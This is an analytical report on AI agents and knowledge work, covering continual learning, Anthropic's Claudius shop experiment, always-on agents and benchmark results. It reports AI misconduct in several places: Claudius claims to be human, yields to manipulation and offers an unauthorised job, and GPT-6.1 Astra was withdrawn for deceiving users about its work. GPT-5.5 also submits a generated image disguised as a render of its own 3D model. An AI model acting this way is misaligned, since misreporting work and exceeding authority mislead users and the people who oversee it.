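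Patel compares revising a model's prompt to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Each student is sent away at the first mistake, and the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become, and Patel thinks a model with a carefully revised prompt is in the same position as the newest student. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have been lost. He gave even odds that an AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

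The saxophone example suits Patel's argument because playing one is a bodily skill that hardly anyone can put into words. Much of what a new analyst learns is easy to write down, such as account codes, deadlines, and who approves what. Other parts are harder to write down, such as knowing how bluntly to tell a department head that her team overspent. The dispute is largely about how much of a job can be written down, and Patel's examples, which come from editing, tend to be skills that can't easily be.

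Patel concedes that models already learn within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, but after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, it begins to make good ones. He complains that the model loses this understanding when the session ends. A large enough context window would keep it for longer.

Another reply is that the agent can write down what it has learned before the session ends. Patel expects this to work tolerably well in software, where most of what matters is already text, and badly elsewhere. Even in software, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked hard for because the summary left out the reason for it.

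The remaining reply is that the model needn't learn at the firm if its developer has already trained it for the job. Patel quotes Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that even if AI progress stalls, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years because data on them is easy enough to collect. In a follow-up essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel answers that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that if models were about to learn on the job by themselves, paying to train them on web browsers and Excel would be pointless.

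That doesn't quite follow, because training one model to use Excel could be cheaper than having a million copies each learn it at work, even if every copy were able to. The stronger objection to retraining is that a general release can include knowledge many firms share, such as how accountants treat prepaid licences, but won't include what one firm's finance director said on Tuesday.

### What agents gained from experience in 2026

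Researchers can measure what experience adds by running the same agent twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this for six kinds of work, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those 15 queries it doesn't use.

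The measure of learning is

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Suppose an agent needs 10 of the 15 queries when it starts fresh, which gives it a score of 1/3. When it remembers earlier questions, it needs an average of 7.5, which gives it a score of 1/2. If the maximum score is 1, its gain is (1/2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 25%. The best system gained 25.4% across the six kinds of work.

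That system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context and no memory software. The same model with a notepad that it kept up to date gained 18.2%. It also seems to have started from a lower base, because it finished only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with no history. A more elaborate system called ACE, which updates a playbook after every task, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at about $63 per full run.

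The first reply to Patel therefore does best in this test. Written notes did less well, and with GPT-5.4 the notepad improved results less than any other system tested on that model. But an agent can keep everything only while it all fits in the context window. Forty database questions might fit, but a year of a department's correspondence would not, so an office agent will eventually need summaries, notes or search. Asawa and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may take better notes.

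Halfway through the database task, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, which made some of what the agents had learned false. Agents often kept early wrong beliefs even after being told their answers were wrong. They also gave too much weight to the most recent tasks when an older one was more relevant.

Notes did better in an experiment at IBM. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues had an agent review its own records on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, and write one to three short lessons per task. Typical failures were reading only part of a long list, picking the wrong person, and giving an answer when the task asked for none. A program then merged similar lessons into guidelines. With all 191 guidelines in its context, DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 9.5 percentage points. Its scenario completion rate, which requires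 success on every variant of a task, rose by 16.1 points, so the guidelines seem to have made it more consistent. They found that the right number of guidelines depends on the model, and that a strong model keeps improving as the list grows.

These are the sort of small improvements that Patel said models couldn't pick up. But they are also easy to state in a sentence, and they concern software, where he expected notes to work. The result therefore counts against the broad version of his claim, but not against the version about taste and judgement.

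*Continual Learning Exam* tests something closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task consists of five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The agent keeps its notes and skills throughout, while its weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second submission after each failure.

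These figures understate how often the agent passed the levels it attempted, because one failure ends a ladder. The percentages correspond to 286 levels passed and 28 ladders completed. The other 92 ladders each ended with a failed level, so the agent passed 76% of the 378 levels it attempted. An agent that learned nothing and had a 76% chance at every level would, on average, pass about 47% of the levels and complete 25% of the ladders, which is close to the actual result. Later assignments may be harder, so a steady pass rate could still hide some learning, but the totals are not evidence of any. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a second submission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points, though part of that gain comes from having another try.

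Memory can also make an agent worse over time. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), teams of agents worked through long sequences of coding and research tasks with three memory designs. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one design improved performance for most of the sequence, but the other two were making it much worse by the end. A firm could easily have concluded from a week's trial that either of those two worked.

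These results show that agents can use text to carry some learning from one task to the next, and that current agents use only a fraction of what they could learn from experience. None of the results compares an agent with a new employee in the same job over several months, which is what Patel's bet is about.

### Claude runs a shop

The best-known test of an agent with persistent resources was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claude in charge of the shop, which sold snacks, drinks and special orders to staff. The agent, named Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people stocked the shelves. From the beginning, it could search the web and keep notes.

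In the first phase, Claudius found suppliers of unusual products well enough, but it lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and it quoted prices and delivery times without checking them. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In its June 2025 review, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", but thought that better tools and models could fix most of the failures.

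Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave Claudius a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The inventory system now always displayed what each item had cost. New instructions made Claudius research prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic also added two agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a designer of custom merchandise called Clothius. Over the same period, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5.

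The shop began to make money. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Clothius also helped, probably because it had a clearly separate job. Many of its products earned a decent profit.

Seymour Cash, the manager agent, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Some nights the two agents got into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so the manager had the same weaknesses as the agent it managed, much as an agent that checks its own report can repeat a misreading.

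The agents also made mistakes that would worry an employer. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After another report, this time of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who reported it as a guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to make the offer and the pay was below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had chosen "Big Dawg", then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir himself had been elected to run the business. People still delivered the goods and had to step in when some of the agents' dealings with customers went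 wrong.

The sales figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the additions and how much from the newer models, because Anthropic changed both together and kept revising the setup throughout. Customers' behavior also changed, since many had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. A clean test would need four shops, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new setup.

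The additions probably account for much of the improvement in routine trading, while handling manipulation and unusual legal questions depends more on the model. Even a much better model has to look up or guess a purchase price that isn't on the screen, so displaying it should help any model. Collecting payment before ordering also protects the shop whichever model runs it. But a customer database would not have helped Claudius with the onion law or the invented votes. Those were errors of knowledge and judgement, and Anthropic suspects that many of them stem from training the model to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

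Andon Labs also built a simulated counterpart, Vending-Bench, in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees over a run of more than 20 million tokens. In the original experiments, published in February 2025, even the best models failed in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. These failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, which suggests that a bigger memory alone would not have prevented them. Unlike the office shop, a simulation can give two models the same tools and the same customers, but it can't reproduce the newsroom where Anthropic sent Claudius next, with reporters looking for free goods.

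### Always-on agents

In September 2026, two large companies began selling agents that have their own computer in the cloud and keep working when nobody is talking to them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a personal agent with a dedicated virtual machine that holds the agent, the user's data and the logins for connected services. Muse remembers details the user mentioned once, continues long tasks after the user closes the app, and comes back to the user when something changes or it needs approval. It launched in the United States, and most of its uses are free. Meta's examples are mainly personal tasks, such as selling a car or planning a dinner party.

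OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes agents aimed more at work. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, between requests, a dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he agreed. A simple loop that starts only when someone gives it a task would have missed the invoice, because the tester had forgotten about it.

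OpenAI at first offered dots only on its more expensive plans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that this was because they need a lot of computing power. On December 2, after improvements in efficiency, the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots learn what matters to their users and "get things done your way". Patel predicted in 2025 that developers would release a broken early version of continual learning long before one that learns like a person. It is too early to tell whether dots are that early version, because that depends on how much they improve over months of use and they have been on sale for only ten weeks.

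There is little evidence about their use at work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a trial by Casey Newton, a journalist who writes the newsletter Platformer. His agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill out an insurance broker's form by finding his lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his effort. This is one person's impression after limited testing, and he runs a small business and can give the agent access to any of its papers. Still, the insurance form is consistent with the earlier finding that agents can do more with access to the right records.

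In mid-August 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This figure covers agents in general, not dots specifically, and measures how much the agents run rather than how much of their work anyone keeps. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

### What persistence costs

Stored facts go out of date. Suppose each of an agent's notes has a 2% chance of becoming false in any month, and the monthly report relies on ten of them. After a year without corrections, the chance that all ten are still true is 0.98^120, or about 9%. If someone reviews and corrects the notes every month, the chance at the end of each month is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The review takes time and has to continue for as long as the agent is in use.

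False entries can also come from outside the agent. The staff member who claimed all those votes for "Big Dawg" needed to convince Claudius only once. An agent that writes such a claim into its notes will treat it as established in every later session, and a reader may have no way to tell where it came from. The agent's own reports can be false too. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. If an agent falsely records a task as done in a permanent log, it can mislead every later session that relies on the log, as well as the original user.

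An agent may also store information where the people who need it can't see it. Reynar, who writes for a company that sells workflow software, points out that each person's first dot works for that person. If a supplier emails one employee a new renewal date, that employee's dot may record it while the colleagues who have to act on it don't hear about it. Firms have long had this problem with people's inboxes, and personal agents could make it less visible.

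Most of all, a persistent agent needs standing access. It has to read the ledger and invoices to explain a budget overrun, send email in the firm's name to follow up with the supplier, and have a way to pay the bill. Each permission makes the agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more damaging. Anthropic never gave Claudius a payment interface, so Claudius had to ask a person before it bought anything.

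Makers of always-on agents limit the danger by separating the agent from its permissions. Muse can use a password without seeing it, and a second agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes user-defined rules and a separate check before a dot acts. These controls resemble the ones firms use for people, such as spending limits and a second signature, and they slow work in a similar way, since each approval uses a little of the time the agent saves.

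OpenAI has also tested how often its models cause harm with the access they have, using difficult business situations in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra caused harm 89% less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and about a quarter as often as Claude Fable 5.1. An employer would need to know the absolute rate too. If the older model caused harm in 10% of such situations, the new one would do so in about 1%, which may be acceptable for a shared dashboard but not for payroll. An agent that works around the clock will also meet more of these situations than one that waits for instructions.

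## How much paid knowledge work can the best-equipped agents complete?

In November 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Newer models probably account for most of the rise, though the testers also gave agents a much better harness during the year. Most of the projects involve design, video, audio or 3D modelling. The best agents score between 60% and 75% on some tests closer to the monthly budget report, but those tests have shorter tasks and their graders apply different standards.

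### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* test from work that professionals had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from other sources. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects in 23 fields. Each project consists of a brief, its accompanying files, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were 28.9 hours and $633 because a few projects were very large.

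One client supplied pictures of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five short animations to advertise them. Another wanted a web page where visitors could explore why some countries score higher on happiness than others. The agent receives the brief and files and submits finished work without being able to ask questions.

Three people then compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equal to the professional's, or accept it as better. The automation rate is the share of projects where the client would accept the agent's work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item on a design project's checklist and still produce something unprofessional. The judges don't penalise the agent for leaving out something minor if the professional left it out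 too.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They rechecked every project the judges had passed, and they judged 50 random projects themselves and found no good work that the judges had rejected. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out a false rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

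To find out why agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Many deliverables had several of these faults. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

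A harness could help with some of these faults more than others. A short program can catch a corrupt file or an eight-second video, but it can't detect that a ring looks cheap. In one project, the client wanted a new cut of stone in an existing engagement ring. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, describes an agent that ignored the client's picture and submitted two newly generated rings that didn't match each other. By July 2026, Fable 5 could produce a 3D model and much better renders of this ring, but the prongs that held the stone were still too crude for professional work.

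The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. For example, agents could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or make Halloween advertisements for a food company. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating something from a simple prompt and bad at editing existing work or following a precise brief with many steps.

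### From six projects to 99

When the index came out in October 2025, Manus had the best score, completing six projects, or 2.5% of the set. Those six were worth $1,720, only 1.2% of the set's total value of $143,991. The table gives the best scores since then, along with some of their closest rivals.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 | 6 |
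| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17 | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

The scores up to July come from Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects. Some gaps are small; Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, differ by one project. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points in either direction for Fable 5's score and about 6 for Fable 5.2's, so the difference between the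 two scores would be far too large to be due to chance.

The Decoder and other outlets first reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its final score of 15.8% implies that it passed about three of them.

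Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, which was only two months older. Much of the jump may come from better vision and design. In Anthropic's table, the score without tools on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, rose from about 45% to 73%, while the share of grading criteria met on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects and for making animations and videos in code, skills that many of the freelance projects need. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that agents doing other work, such as accounting, have become twice as useful since September.

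### How much of the rise came from the harness?

The agents of October 2025 probably performed below their ability. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that the original setup had little relevant software installed and stopped agents after an hour. One of its harnesses also pushed agents to use a particular video generator, so a model that planned a good advertisement could still fail because the generator garbled the text on screen.

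The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the testers had changed almost every part of the setup by July 2026.

| | Original setup, 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | OpenHands, a computer-use harness from Scale AI, or the developer's own product | Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing on the screen |
| Software | Few professional applications | More than 30, for 3D, design, video, audio and documents |
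| Time limit | One hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Hardware | Ordinary virtual machine | A powerful graphics processor when the project needs one |
| Review before delivery | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

The critic works in a loop with the worker, the agent that does the project. When the worker thinks it has finished, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because workers were too optimistic about their own output. The Center reports that the loop improves results, but gives no score for the worker without the critic.

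As in Claude's shop, the model and the setup changed together, so the published scores can't separate their effects, though they do provide some clues. Even with more time and software, the models of late 2025 completed few projects. Claude Opus 4.5 completed only nine (3.75%), although the testers told Brand and Burnham that they had considerably extended the time limit and installed more software before testing it.

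Computer use, meaning control of a mouse and keyboard, didn't help at first either. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in both of their harnesses, it completed 1.7% of the projects with OpenHands, which works through typed commands, and 0.8% with the computer-use harness. The difference, four projects against two, could easily be luck, but there was no sign of a benefit. Having a program such as Blender, which is used for 3D modelling, does little for an agent that can't yet operate it.

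A higher spending limit would have made little difference by itself. The average deliverable in the original test cost $2.34 to produce, and no agent reached the $30 limit. Agents stopped when they assessed their work as complete or ran out of time. A critic that sends work back for revision leads the agent to spend more, so the larger budget and the critic probably helped mainly in combination.

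In the clearest comparison, Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Both ran in Claude Code with the same applications, loop and 24-hour limit. Fable 5 had three times the spending limit, but it cost more per token, and the testers set both spending limits so that few projects would reach them. Most of the 18-project gap must therefore come from the model.

Between February and July the best score rose by 28 projects, from 10 to 38. If 18 of those are the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same setup, the other 10 are the difference between Opus 4.6 in the old setup and Opus 4.8 in the new one, and some of those 10 also come from the better model. The new harness may still have added more than 10 projects to Fable 5's score. A critic's complaint helps only if the worker can fix the problem, so Fable 5 may have gained more from the critic than Opus 4.8 did, and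 it might have completed far fewer than 28 projects in the February setup.

The November jump is stronger evidence that the model itself made the difference. Anthropic's table refers readers to the system card for the harness and spending limits, but it gives the effort settings, which control how long a model reasons. Fable 5.1 ran at its highest setting, while Fable 5.2 ran at "high", which is below its highest. If the two models otherwise had the same setup, neither the harness nor longer reasoning can explain the extra 56 projects.

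To measure the harness effect directly, the testers could run an older and a newer model in both setups. They could then remove one part of the July setup at a time, starting with the critic. Each round of 240 projects could cost up to $36,000 in computing with Fable 5, and human judges working at the original pace would need about 137 hours in total to give three verdicts per project.

Even then, the test would detect only large effects. Suppose that without the critic, Fable 5 fails 12 of the 38 projects it had completed and completes four others it had failed. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Several attempts at each project would help separate the critic's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

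The July setup may still have held agents back. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a program for designing mechanical parts, don't run on Linux, so agents had to use weaker free alternatives. In July, agents still worked on a Linux desktop with GIMP and FreeCAD, while the professionals whose work they had to match could use any software they liked.

### Why people still have to judge the work

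Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built a judging agent that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's version. The testers calibrated it on four earlier agents, adjusting a single threshold until it passed about 3.3% of their work, the same share that human judges had passed. They then used it to judge two models that weren't part of the calibration.

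| Model | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the automated judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 |

The judge ranked the agents almost correctly but greatly overrated the new ones. It accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, 28 of its acceptances were wrong, and a firm that relied on it would have sent clients about two bad projects for every good one.

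One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on that model. A judge can detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The critic in the loop has the same weakness, so it probably catches missing files and short videos more reliably than fakes.

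The calibration may have made the problem worse. The earlier agents often failed in obvious ways, so a judge could match the human pass rate without being good at detecting subtle faults. Newer models produce work that looks finished, so a threshold strict enough to catch the old failures misses many of the new ones. A firm could have the same problem if it upgrades its model but keeps its old automatic checks.

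### Longer projects were not harder

The July results also complicate the use of time horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for agents when they take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rates of the three July models stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's hours increased. The Center for AI Safety therefore continues to report the automation rate instead of calculating time horizons from the index.

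This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on how errors add up, which depends on the number of steps the agent takes rather than the hours a person would need. Digital art can take a professional many hours and an agent a few minutes. Other jobs are quick for a specialist but still beyond current agents, such as writing down the musical notes in a recording or testing a real-time game. When a test mixes such different work, the type of project can matter more than its length.

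Length could still matter within one kind of work. A four-hour floor plan may be easier for an agent than a 40-hour one, even if both are easier than transcribing a song. The July data include too few successes to tell. Opus 4.8 completed only 20 projects, so splitting them into five groups by length would leave about four in each. The times are also rough, since the freelancers reported their own hours and gave none for 16% of the projects. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a much better test.

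For an employer, the finding means that how long a task takes an analyst is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. A two-day job reformatting 60 spreadsheets may suit an agent better than a 20-minute job that requires noticing that a chart looks misleading.

### Two tests closer to office work

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests meant to measure economically valuable work. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy.

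| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Where they come from | Past freelance projects | Written by professionals for the test | Written by professionals for the test |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Usual result | Images, video, 3D models, web pages | A text answer | Office documents |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what is needed |
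| Who judges | People, against the professional's work | A language model, with a checklist | People, against the professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The tasks in APEX-Agents are the most like searching for the missing invoice in the monthly report. In one, an agent has to work out what a company's shareholders would receive if it converted into a property investment trust. The relevant documents are in a file system with duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other companies. Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic this artificial clutter is. Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less like ordinary work.

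In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The September scores are on version 1.1, which has its own dataset, so some of the 45-point difference may come from the tasks rather than from better agents. Testing Opus 4.6 on version 1.1 would show how much.

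Brand and Burnham also suspected that the original harness made the February score too low. It was a simple loop with 79 tools, and the model had to decide which to keep in its context. Many only wrapped ordinary Python libraries for editing documents, which models already know how to use. They thought agents would probably have done better writing code directly in a harness such as Claude Code. This is plausible, since a shorter tool list was also part of what helped a small model find unusual sensor readings.

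The September scores might also overstate how well agents do unfamiliar work, because the tasks are public and can end up in training data. Mercor examined this problem with BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original questions and 60.5% on a version with new ones. The new questions may be harder, but Sonnet 5.5's score fell by only 14 points, so the public scores also didn't reflect real differences between models.

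GDPval produced the highest scores of the three tests in February, when GPT-5.2 Pro beat the professional in 60% of comparisons and tied in another 14%. Its tasks resemble everyday office work. In one, the agent has to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a price list and international standards that it has to find online.

The 74% is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's document to the professional's or called a tie, not the share of work that a firm could use. Graders called a tie in 14% of cases, so an agent exactly as good as the professional would win 43% of the time and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore somewhat better than the average professional at producing a document that graders prefer. However, an agent that wins most comparisons could still produce unusable work in some of those it loses, which matters a great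 deal if the document is a legal filing.

GDPval may also have understated some models' abilities. Its testers ran Claude through the ordinary chat website, and Brand and Burnham think it might have done better in a harness made for longer work. Web access has the opposite effect, because about 5% of the tasks ask for an analysis as of a past date, such as a forecast of an energy market for early 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened.

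On GDPval, as on the Remote Labor Index, an automated grader cannot replace human graders. The GDPval grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. APEX-Agents relies entirely on a language model for grading, but its checklists list specific facts the answer must contain, such as a figure or a clause. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because checking one fact is much easier than judging whether a client would accept a building design.

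How ready a model appears for the job depends on the test. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents but only 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index. It also had the top score in September, 61.8%, on APEX-Accounting, in which agents use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. That score is the best available guide to the monthly budget report, and it suggests a leading agent would get much of the work right but someone would still have to check every report.

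Opus 5.5 may have scored lower on the freelance projects because they are much longer, most need good visual judgement, and a client has to accept the whole delivery. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0% of *Agents' Last Exam* but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in a modified version of the same harness. In both pairs of results, the kind of work seems to matter more than the harness.

### What the tests leave out

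The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also left out search engine optimisation, because nobody can judge the results immediately, and most legal work, because the files contain personal information. Accounting and bookkeeping don't appear in the categories they list. Many of the remaining projects produce something a judge can look at or listen to, which explains the emphasis on design.

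The missing categories bias the automation rate in both directions. Agents would probably do worse on projects that depend on conversations with a client, so leaving those out raises the rate. But the researchers excluded most writing for websites, businesses and advertisements, partly because agents could already do much of it. Including those jobs would have raised the rate, perhaps considerably in 2025. The 41.3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of freelance work that agents can complete.

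All three tests give the agent a complete set of instructions and accept a single delivery. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and ask for revisions. This could make the work harder for an agent, but it could also make it easier, because a client who sees an early draft can correct a misunderstanding before it ruins the project. The ban on questions probably explains some of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, where the agent gets only the written brief but the professional had the chance to clear up ambiguities in it.

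The tests also isolate each task from the rest of a business. An agent that prepares a quote in a test doesn't need to know that the customer pays late or that the firm wants to leave that market. Brand and Burnham conclude that agents with higher scores should be more useful assistants, but that even near-perfect scores would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work and found that none met the organisation's standard for employees.

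No one can combine the scores into a single share of paid knowledge work, because that would require a sample of everything people are paid to do at a computer, weighted by the hours or money spent on it. GDPval comes closest in its choice of industries, but it has 30 tasks for each occupation, whether it employs thousands of people or millions. The Remote Labor Index counts a $50 project and a $5,000 project equally in its automation rate. Weighting by price would be more informative for the newest models, since the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed could be worth much more or much less than 41.3% of the total price.

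## Why does completing tasks not amount to replacing a worker?

A freelance client pays for one finished project, while an employer pays someone to do a stream of different work and notice when part of it has gone wrong. The research group Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In November 2026, no model passed, although Claude Fable 5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

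### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

The first attempt was informal. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks, mostly from his own job, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it.

One task was to rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and it had no feature for comparing settings. Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey data. The first draft had no graphs and left out some survey questions. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.

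The remaining task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

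Ho gave even odds that an agent could build the website by late 2027, do the copying by mid-2028 and write the article by around the end of 2028. He finds writing an article much easier than building such a website, but expected agents to take longer to learn to write one. He used ordinary products with little preparation, so better tools might have changed some of the results. For example, a short script that converts a Google document into the website's file format would probably have done much of the copying.

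Epoch's October test was more systematic. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

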